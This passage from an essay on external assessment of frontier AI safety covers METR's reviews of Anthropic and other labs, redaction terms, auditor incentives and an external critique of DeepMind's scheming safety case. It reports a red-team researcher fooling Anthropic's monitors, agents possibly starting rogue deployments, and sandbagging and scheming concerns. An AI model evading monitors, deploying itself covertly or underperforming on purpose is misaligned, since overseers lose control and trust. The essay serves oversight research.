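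Reviewers can object to the question a safety case addresses, as METR did in May when it said that full automation was the wrong thing to rule out. The threshold in the July policy concerns the speed of progress, which is closer to what METR wanted, though METR's objection may not have influenced it. In August, Anthropic also made its choice of threats easier to challenge. The table of contents of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient" among those about misalignment. A reviewer can dispute that claim like any other, but the author still decides how to respond.

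Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to do the job. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also says that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

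The reviews are some evidence against the first complaint. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and disputed a threshold in November, which a captured reviewer would have been unlikely to do. Social ties may still have softened its judgement in ways the published text doesn't show. The field is small, and most people who know enough to review a frontier model will know someone who built it.

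The complaint about authority is stronger. All the reviews that covered Opus 4.6 came after its release, so they could not have informed the decision to release it. HSE's assessors could send an operator a formal note and delay acceptance until the operator answered. METR's main sanction is to publish its disagreement, and in May and October 2026 Anthropic had the right to block publication.

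## Safety assessments written by an independent organisation

An independent assessor gathers its own evidence and writes its own conclusion, so it can disagree with the developer even if the developer hasn't written a safety argument. METR has done this twice for frontier AI in 2026, first at four companies and then in more depth at Anthropic. The assessor decides what to ask, obtains the models and internal data, runs tests, drafts the report, agrees with the company on what to keep confidential, and publishes. The developer can still have considerable control over the report, because the assessor needs its permission to see the evidence and to publish it.

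The assessor has the most freedom in choosing the questions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three that METR would like to investigate at any developer: whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misbehaviour than the developer has recorded, whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. A developer that writes its own case can leave out any of these questions.

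### Four companies, one month

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR asked whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw text of the model's reasoning. Each also supplied unpublished information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

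METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, or what the agents could do, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure, according to a later METR progress report. For motive, it relied mainly on real incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour. For opportunity, it drew partly on the work of the METR researcher who had probed Anthropic's monitoring from inside. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

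METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. A week before publication, METR sent all four a draft for information only, and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR described this as an improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit some reports for approval.

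METR also says that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw without METR telling anyone, as long as it hadn't yet approved the use of its information. A company that saw a damaging private report would have had a strong reason to do so. Four companies finished the exercise, but these terms would have hidden a fifth that started and then withdrew. As in Dye's model, readers therefore can't treat a company's silence as bad news.

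METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some details that supported its main claims were redacted without a note. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. That may have helped to keep four competitors in the same exercise, but it means readers can't tell which company has the weakest monitoring.

METR admits that its working relationships with the companies affected its judgement calls. It needs those relationships to do its work, and they were one reason it offered the silent exit and resisted relatively few redactions. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Most careful authors would leave out such a claim, but if METR didn't hold flattering claims to the same standard, its report would favour the companies even if every sentence in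 it was true. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't measure how much the relationships affected them. A commenter on METR's summary thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's second assessment was narrower and examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it between 12 August and 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR list quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

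METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

The published calculation uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate has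 doubled, that guess implies it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's help.

Nobody could have made this estimate properly from outside. The unreleased models make it much harder to believe that progress made one jump and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that it did.

Anthropic's August Risk Report had already described a large speed-up from AI that had "not yet" reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and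 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and two is trivial as a measurement, and Anthropic's public sentence was literally true of that indicator. But Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at a doubling, and a reader of "not yet" would have thought the company was more certain of being below that threshold than it was. METR's estimate couldn't show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold either, because its confidence interval included values on both sides. METR's clearest contribution was to show that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public. It could do this without new experiments because it had permission to read both versions and write about the difference.

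In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a British parliamentary committee, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), says the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. METR found no danger that Anthropic had missed, but it gave the public a second estimate from people who had examined the data and had no product to sell. A second estimate is useful even when it nearly matches the first, though this one would be more useful if readers could see what it was based on.

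### The evidence that stayed inside

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence but left METR's highest-level conclusions about risk intact. To show readers what was missing, METR published a table of the important evidence, marking what it could and could not discuss. It couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious loss, because that analysis would help readers judge whether the acceleration will continue or fade.

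METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Because readers could not see this evidence, they had to trust METR's judgement in interpreting it as well as its accuracy in reporting it.

In September, Cotra (2026), a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, had argued against putting readers in this position. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she accepts that outside scientists must generally trust an evaluator not to lie, but thinks they should be able to read its evidence and form their own view on the difficult questions. Publishing the evidence also shows which evaluators are competent, and makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. She said METR's August report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform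 for sharing AI models, had come fairly close to this ideal. METR's November assessment of Anthropic fell well short of it, though Anthropic decided on the redactions.

Cotra also doubts that outsiders should spend most of their effort checking developers' claims, which are usually too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather they investigated the major questions by forming and testing hypotheses, as scientists do. This is a strong argument for an independent author, because a reviewer who starts from the developer's document has to work with its vague claims. Redaction is also a bigger problem for this kind of investigation, since a scientific paper without its data persuades few people.

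Members of Parliament couldn't see the unredacted report either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for it. White refused in a letter on 4 December 2026, saying that the missing information was too sensitive to share. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish information doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private.

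As part of a broader proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A few people outside the company could then check the assessor's reasoning without helping the company's competitors. The public would still have to trust those people, but would no longer depend on the assessor alone.

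### The new terms of October 2026

METR published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. Its most important part for an author is the right to tell readers about redactions, which METR used in the November assessment.

The next day Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't make everything public, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see this information and report evidence and reasoned conclusions. It is also working with the non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

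Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but METR's notice on the November assessment mentions only a right to redact. Anthropic could therefore remove evidence, but it could not remove the conclusion or hide that evidence was missing. This is much better for readers than the spring arrangement, under which a company could be removed from the report entirely. METR still had no right to access, and would have had little to write about if Anthropic had withdrawn it.

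In November, OpenAI made its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developer. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

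| Assessment | The company's control over the report | What the assessor can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, spring 2026 | Could withdraw silently, and redact or anonymise its non-public information | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Could redact non-public information | Whether there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
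| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Can request redactions of confidential information, and can decline to attest to what staff say | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |

OpenAI also agreed not to request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. This may be hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about a frontier model will often contain something confidential. The rule on conversations is more worrying, because employees may be an assessor's only source of evidence about a problem. The Piper Alpha inquiry learned a great deal from people who described how the work was really done.

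The assessors don't fully control the questions either. METR sets its own priorities in its alignment assessment, but only for one training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind so far. Apollo's brief is to assess four claims, including that training did not reward subversion. Such assessors choose their own tests and write their own conclusions, but the developer has helped decide what they assess.

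### Who picks the assessor, and who pays

In each of these cases the developer agreed to the assessment, and could have chosen a different assessor or none. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that developers may involve outsiders when and as deeply as is most likely to produce useful results. That discretion makes sense if the assessment is a service to the developer, but it is a weakness if the public is meant to rely on the result.

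Other industries have had this problem for much longer, and one government let economists test a solution. Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, required yearly environmental audits of many of its more polluting plants. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the pollution in its smoke and waste water and reported to the state's regulator. The regulator could order a plant to close.

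*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator, covering 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

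The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (the soot and dust in smoke), but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limits. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

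Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more honestly when somebody else had chosen and paid them and might check their figures. The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

In AI too, an outsider whose income depends on the company it assesses has a reason to please that company, and may do so even when the work is legally an independent audit. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. Gyges objects that tokens are worth money, possibly millions of dollars, even if METR would never resell them. In the November assessment, METR used the free tokens mostly to analyse Anthropic's data. Tokens used for that purpose seem more like equipment for the assessment than payment for it,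 but an organisation that also relies on them for its other research has more to lose by displeasing the developer.

Paying METR from a central pool would do little to relieve the pressure it describes, which comes from its need for access. In the Gujarat experiment, polluting plants had to admit whichever auditor they were assigned, but an AI developer that dislikes its assessor can stop cooperating. Central payment would therefore have to come with a right of entry that the developer couldn't withdraw. The next best option would be for the developer to name its assessor in advance and commit to making any withdrawal public.

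Random assignment would be harder to copy. It requires a pool of interchangeable assessors, and frontier AI has only a few, with different skills. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, while SecureBio specialises in biological risks, so a lottery might choose an assessor without the right expertise. The pool is also small enough for companies to compete for its members. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A fixed fee wouldn't remove the conflict of interest of an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it is assessing.

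AI safety assessment could adopt repeat measurement sooner than any other part of the Gujarat experiment. A second team could rerun a sample of an assessor's tests on the same saved version of a model, or redo its calculations from the unredacted data. But some findings can't be checked by measurement. In Gujarat, a technician could compare an auditor's reading with a fresh sample from the same chimney. No instrument can check METR's guess that AI caused 80 per cent of an acceleration, so a second team could only say whether it would have made the same guess. A bonus for accuracy would also work only for findings that can be checked.

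The fall in pollution is the finding that applies least to AI assessments. The plants cut their pollution because honest reports went to a regulator that could punish them. METR's reports go to the public and to the company, and neither has to act on them. Even if better incentives made AI assessments more honest, somebody with authority would still have to act on them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend some of the same remedies. They want disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They call the search for other ways to pay auditors urgent. They also want a non-profit body, modelled on the one that inspects financial auditors in the United States, to oversee the auditors and have the power to withdraw their accreditation. Several contributors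 work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo, so they would benefit from more audits but would also be subject to the restrictions.

### Four levels of assurance

An assessor who has talked to a chatbot for a week and one who has worked inside the company for months can both call themselves independent. To distinguish between such assessments, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, numbered by how much confidence an audit can justify. To reach a higher level, an auditor needs more access to sources such as model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

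AAL-1 describes best practice as of January 2026, when the levels were proposed. The auditor sees some non-public information but relies heavily on what the company supplies, and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor would take still less for granted and examine a wider range of systems and internal processes. An AAL-4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived the auditor about anything significant. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically and organisationally feasible, and call for research and early trials.

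METR's two assessments seem to fall between the first two levels. The Frontier Risk Report covered whole companies, including models used only internally, which fits AAL-2, but it relied on the companies' statements for important facts. One was that they hadn't deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. If that were false, a readable chain of reasoning would be less reassuring. METR had richer data for the November assessment, but on only one question at one company. Neither assessment could rule out deception by a determined developer.

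The levels are useful because they separate the assessor's honesty from the strength of its evidence. An honest assessor with AAL-1 access may be able to justify only a cautious conclusion. But a single number could mislead people if they assume that a high level of assurance on one question extends to questions nobody examined.

To keep assessments current, the proposal would also have auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and a finding would lapse when its assumptions stopped holding. METR designed the Frontier Risk Report to be repeated periodically, without waiting for a company to release a new model. This suits risks from internal use, since a model can start doing a company's research long before anyone outside the company has heard of it.

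### What the developer no longer has to do

Wilkinson's examples from the North Sea suggest that operators learned about their platforms by writing safety cases. A developer that only supplies data to an assessor might miss this chance to learn, and might find it easier to blame somebody else when things go wrong.

The objection about learning is strongest when the outsider's report replaces the developer's own. Neither of METR's assessments replaced the developer's report. Anthropic wrote its August Risk Report first, which gave METR a definite statement to compare with its own results. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work, because internal teams know their systems so well. A developer that had to finish its own estimate before seeing the assessor's would still do the analysis, and couldn't adjust its answer to match.

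The lost education may also matter less for AI. Occidental mainly needed to put together what its people already knew, whereas many questions about a frontier model can't be answered without an experiment. When the METR researcher fooled Anthropic's monitors, the company learned something it could use, regardless of who drafted the report. But a manager can ignore a finding from METR as easily as one from a consultant, and fifteen interviews don't involve many of Anthropic's staff.

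An assessor that tries to teach the company more may become a less independent author. The main readers of Goodfire's work at OpenAI will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. This is probably a good way to fix problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and people outside OpenAI can't rely on the findings as they could on a report written for them, although Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

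A law could keep the developer accountable as duty holder whoever drafts the report, as offshore law does with operators. In the Nimrod case, the independent adviser's endorsement didn't protect the manufacturer or the ministry from criticism, but it may have reassured them at the time, which would have been the more dangerous effect. A developer could be similarly reassured by an assessor's finding that its risks are low, particularly if it quotes the finding without mentioning the redactions and the date.

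So far, no developer has needed METR's approval before going ahead. The agents in the Frontier Risk Report were already in use inside the companies when METR assessed them, and Anthropic didn't need the November assessment to continue its research. If developers did need an assessor's approval, they would have a better excuse after an accident, because they could point to that approval. The assessor might also become too cautious, because it would share the blame for approving a dangerous model but would rarely hear about a safe one it had delayed.

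## A second team writes the case against safety

Another proposal has a second team argue that the system is not safe enough, rather than try to reach a balanced conclusion as an independent assessor would. The decision-maker then reads the team's document alongside the developer's.

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommend that any company or regulator that uses safety cases for AI put advanced AI systems "on trial" by having a competent group of outside experts write an opposing case. Like Leveson, whom they draw on, they worry that a safety case can leave out an important threat and that the people assessing it may not notice. Ideally, the two sides would answer each other several times in writing and then meet, as happens at the advisory committees of the FDA, the American drug regulator. Clymer and colleagues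 highlight that these committees include outside experts, often let the public take part, put their discussion on record unless it involves trade secrets, and hold a formal vote.

They call the opposing document a "risk case", Haddon-Cave's name for the safety case itself. Unlike him, they let the developer argue for its system and appoint someone else to argue against it.

Buhl and colleagues say a regulator could use the same arrangement to reduce confirmation bias. They treat outside involvement as a goal for a mature system, but don't think anyone should wait for it before using safety cases. The developer still has to write under this proposal. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?*, Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking among the researchers who work on them.

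### Red teams and lists of doubts

The UK's AI Security Institute has described a similar process with one important difference. In Buhl, Hilton and colleagues' diagram of the process, a writer sends the safety case to a red team, which either returns it with feedback or approves it and passes it to the decision-maker, who can also send it back.

This red team can stop a safety case, which the author of an opposing case can't do. But its objections go to the writer, and the decision-maker receives the safety case only after the red team is satisfied. If the red team wrongly drops an objection, the decision-maker may never hear of it. An opposing case shows the decision-maker the disagreement, though a busy one can ignore it. A company could combine the two by letting the red team send the case back and requiring it to give the decision-maker any objections that remain.

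In AI, "red team" usually means people who try to make a model misbehave. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed to a search for flaws in individual models. An opposing case needs both. A team that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin has found useful evidence, but it still has to show which claim in the safety case that evidence defeats. A team can also find a fatal gap in an argument without testing the model.

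It takes less work to make the author list the reasons for doubt, which safety engineers call defeaters, inside the safety case. For a claim that a model can't help hackers, one defeater might be that the testers prompted the model badly. The author then has to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument, or record the defeater as a remaining risk. In a related method called eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows as the author eliminates reasons to doubt it.

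Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a safety case about cyberattacks. All seven components of that part had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3 per cent confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If an opponent cuts confidence in one component to 80 per cent and leaves the other six unchanged, confidence in the conclusion falls to 77 per cent. This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that no other argument supports the conclusion, so an author can defend against such an attack by adding a second line of argument.

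Listing defeaters makes good use of what the author knows, but the author also chooses which defeaters to list and decides when they are settled. Barrett, Fox and colleagues think developers will inevitably have blind spots about their own systems, so they want challengers from inside and outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws.

### Why one investigator won't look for both sides

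One neutral investigator could in principle collect the evidence on both sides. The economic argument for using two opposed investigators comes from *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999). *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends the model.

Suppose a regulator can release an AI model to everybody, refuse it, or allow a limited release. It chooses a limited release if it has no evidence or if it has evidence on both sides, which cancels out. If somebody searches, evidence for general release and evidence against it each turn up with probability 0.5. The regulator can't contract to pay for good evidence, because a court couldn't verify what counts as good, but it can pay according to the decision, which everybody can see.

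Suppose first that the regulator hires one investigator and pays only when the decision moves off the middle. If the investigator looks for evidence on one side, the decision moves half the time. If the investigator looks on both sides, there are four equally likely results: nothing, evidence for, evidence against, or both. The decision moves only when the evidence is all on one side, which is again half the time, so the second search takes effort without raising the investigator's expected pay.

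That assumes the investigator plans both searches in advance. An investigator who sees the first result before starting the second search will continue only if the first found nothing. This works for the investigator three times in four, but it is bad for the regulator. In a quarter of all cases, evidence exists on both sides but the investigator stops after finding one piece, so the decision moves when it should stay in the middle.

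Suppose the regulator hires two advocates, one for each side, and pays each only if their side wins outright. If both search, each has a one in four chance (0.5 × 0.5) of winning by finding something when the other doesn't. An advocate who doesn't search never wins. If a search costs K in effort, a reward of 4K is just enough to make both search. Each then expects to earn K, so the regulator expects to pay 2K in total, which equals the cost of the two searches.

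More generally, if each search succeeds with probability x, each advocate's reward has to be K/[x(1 − x)]. When x is 0.3, a second search raises a single investigator's chance of moving the decision from 30 to 42 per cent. But the investigator's reward has to reach about 8.3K before those 12 points are worth the effort, and the regulator then expects to pay 3.5K for work that costs 2K. With two advocates, the regulator still expects to pay 2K in total. When x is above 0.5, planning a second search lowers the single investigator's chance of being paid.

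An AI developer is already one of these advocates, because it earns money if the regulator lets it release its model. Usually nobody earns anything by finding evidence against release, and an opposing team would fill that gap. The team would need a reason to search, but a bonus for every refusal would be hard to defend in public. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the advocacy model, finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial people, so researchers who already worry about a developer's models may need little extra reward for finding fault with them.

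Beniers and colleagues let the advocates search over two periods. If the developer's side finds something early, the opponent can no longer win outright and can only move the decision back to the middle. The original contract pays nothing for that, so the opponent stops searching. Paying both advocates for the middle outcome would keep them searching, but it would also reward advocates who had done no work. Beniers and colleagues avoid this by having the advocates take turns, so that the regulator can set the second one's reward after seeing what the first has found.

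Taking turns suits safety cases because the developer normally writes first, but it either slows the decision or leaves less time to search for problems. When the developer has good evidence, the opposing team should get credit for securing a limited release or an extra safeguard. If only a refusal counts as success, the team has little reason to work on a model that looks fairly safe.

### Lawyers who bought their facts

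*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) compared investigators who had a side to defend with investigators who didn't. In the laboratory experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a criminal case about a tavern stabbing, where the issue was self-defence.

The students had five chances to buy facts, which got more expensive as they bought more, and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. Some were advocates whose earnings depended partly on the verdict, and others were told to help the judge reach a fair decision. The researchers also varied what students believed about the other lawyer, and whether 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts on sale helped their side.

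Advocates searched harder than neutral lawyers only when most of the facts were against their client. In those cases, advocates facing another advocate bought 27.5 facts on average, and neutral lawyers facing an advocate bought 21.5. Advocates reported almost nothing that hurt their client, while neutral lawyers reported facts for each side in roughly the proportions they had found.

The researchers then put the students' choices together in pairs to see what a judge would have received.

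| Facts found that favoured the client | What two neutral lawyers passed on | The client's advocate and a neutral lawyer | Two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 25% | about 33% | about 36% |
| 50% | about 50% | about 60% | about 50% |
| 75% | about 75% | about 88% | about 64% |

The arrangement in the middle column of results resembles a developer's safety case checked by a neutral reviewer. When the facts were evenly balanced, it left the judge with a view biased towards the client, and using an opposing lawyer instead of a neutral one removed that bias. When three-quarters of the facts favoured the client, the judge's view was too favourable to the client with the neutral lawyer and too unfavourable with the opposing one.

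The top row is the worrying one for safety. When most of the evidence points to danger, the developer has the weaker case and will search hardest for reassuring evidence. The opponent did no better than a neutral lawyer at correcting this. Two neutral lawyers did best in every row, but a developer with a product to sell can't be neutral.

Lind and colleagues found no reliable difference between arrangements in how many separate facts reached the judge. The number was between 18 and 20 under every arrangement, although defenders of adversarial trials often say that such trials bring out more of the facts.

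Each condition had only five to ten pairs, and the researchers measured what the judge would have received, not whether the judge would have decided correctly. The setup also made the opponent's job easier, because both lawyers bought from the same stock at the same prices and neither could invent facts. An opposing team at an AI company would have these advantages only if someone arranged them.

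### When the developer holds the evidence

In the advocates model, each side has the same chance of finding evidence for its case. An AI developer can make those chances unequal because it decides which models, logs and employees outsiders have access to. Suppose limited access cuts the opposing team's chance of finding evidence from 0.5 to 0.1, while the developer's stays at 0.5. The opposing team now wins outright only one time in 20, so it would need a reward of 20K instead of 4K to make the search worthwhile. The developer's chance of an outright win rises from 25 to 45 per cent, even though the AI model hasn't changed.

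The decision-maker may also misread the result. Suppose half of all new models have a serious flaw. A team with full access finds it nine times in ten, and a team that sees only the published documents finds it one time in ten. If the team with full access finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 50 to 9 per cent, but if the other team finds nothing, it falls only to 47 per cent. A decision-maker who treats the two reports alike would be better off without the one based on published documents, because an opponent's failure to find a flaw sounds reassuring. That failure could even shift the burden of proof, an objection Greenblatt considers to his own risk reports.

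*Information gatekeepers*, a study of two adversaries who each pay to gather evidence, finds that when evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side gathers less and the other gathers more. People in a laboratory test behaved much as the theory predicted. Everything either side gathers in the study becomes public, but a developer could gather more evidence and publish only part of it.

The model also assumes that nobody can forge or conceal evidence. Forgery is probably a smaller problem than concealment. Clymer and colleagues point out that it is easy to prove that an AI model has a dangerous ability, by demonstrating it, and much harder to prove that it lacks one. The opposing team therefore has the easier job on this kind of claim, and anybody with the same AI model can repeat its demonstration. But the team needs access to the AI model, preferably the version the developer intends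 to release, without the safeguards that hide its abilities.

Concealment is harder to deal with. Beniers and colleagues cite an older result, by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, that opposed parties can protect even a naive decision-maker, because each has a reason to reveal what the other would like to hide. This works if both sides have the information, but when only the developer has it, the opposing team can do little more than suggest that something is missing. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a party that tries to persuade a court that the other side withheld something, and they find that without proper safeguards such attempts make the court's decisions worse.

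Somebody must then weigh the two documents, and economists disagree about how well this works. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin finds that hearing both parties beats a neutral investigation, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) find that neither procedure is always better. In their model, the adversarial court bases its decision on the most favourable evidence from each side, while the neutral investigator averages all the evidence.

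Judging a system by each side's most extreme result is risky if one side can run many more tests. Suppose test results are spread evenly between −1, which is alarming, and +1, which is reassuring, so that the true average is zero. The best of a developer's 100 results will be about +0.98, and the worst of an opposing team's five will be about −0.67. A decision-maker who averages the two gets +0.16 and concludes that the system is safer than it is. If both sides ran the same number of tests, the two extremes would balance. A decision-maker could correct for the difference only by knowing how many tests each side had run.

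In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains find that the adversarial procedure costs society less for any given level of justice. But they also find that the parties' wealth limits how much they investigate, which can produce large inequalities. The inquisitorial procedure may then be better, because the state controls the whole budget. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to fund red-teaming organisations and encourage other outside experts, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the opposing case as into the safety case. Matching a frontier developer's effort could take a lot of money and a large share of the few people who can do the work.

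### Three counter-cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro

Nobody appears to have published a full opposing case for a frontier AI model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes the closest attempt so far. Six outsiders spent about a day a week for three months attacking a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as Leveson recommends.

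The safety case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Its first premise was that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, and the stealth of a top human. Its second was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, according to the company's tests, and so could not cause severe harm by scheming.

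The reviewers attacked the first step by looking for severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases one change got past ordinary controls. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, but the reviewers found that its support for this was little more than an analogy.

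CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's losses don't meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which included losses above $1 billion. The reviewers supplied that definition because Google DeepMind hadn't given one. Both events were accidents, so they don't show that a model could do the same on purpose without anyone noticing its intentions. But a harmful change that passes inspection when nobody is hiding anything weakens the claim that harm requires exceptional stealth.

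On the second step, the reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

From this work the team built three counter-cases:

- The tests can't carry the conclusion. Google DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, the tests of situational awareness were narrow, and the stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested.
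- The argument relies on human oversight without saying what the oversight consists of. AI systems work faster than employees, produce more than people can check, and may all make the same mistake at once.
- Testing a product is never enough by itself in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which also examine the organisation and its procedures.

Google DeepMind's own safety case listed several defeaters (reasons its argument might fail), and the second counter-case builds on some of them. An author's list of doubts can therefore help an opponent. The list had less effect on the company's own conclusion: according to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, Google DeepMind called the defeaters important but still concluded that the safety case would hold for the near future, without estimating the risks or explaining why they were acceptable.

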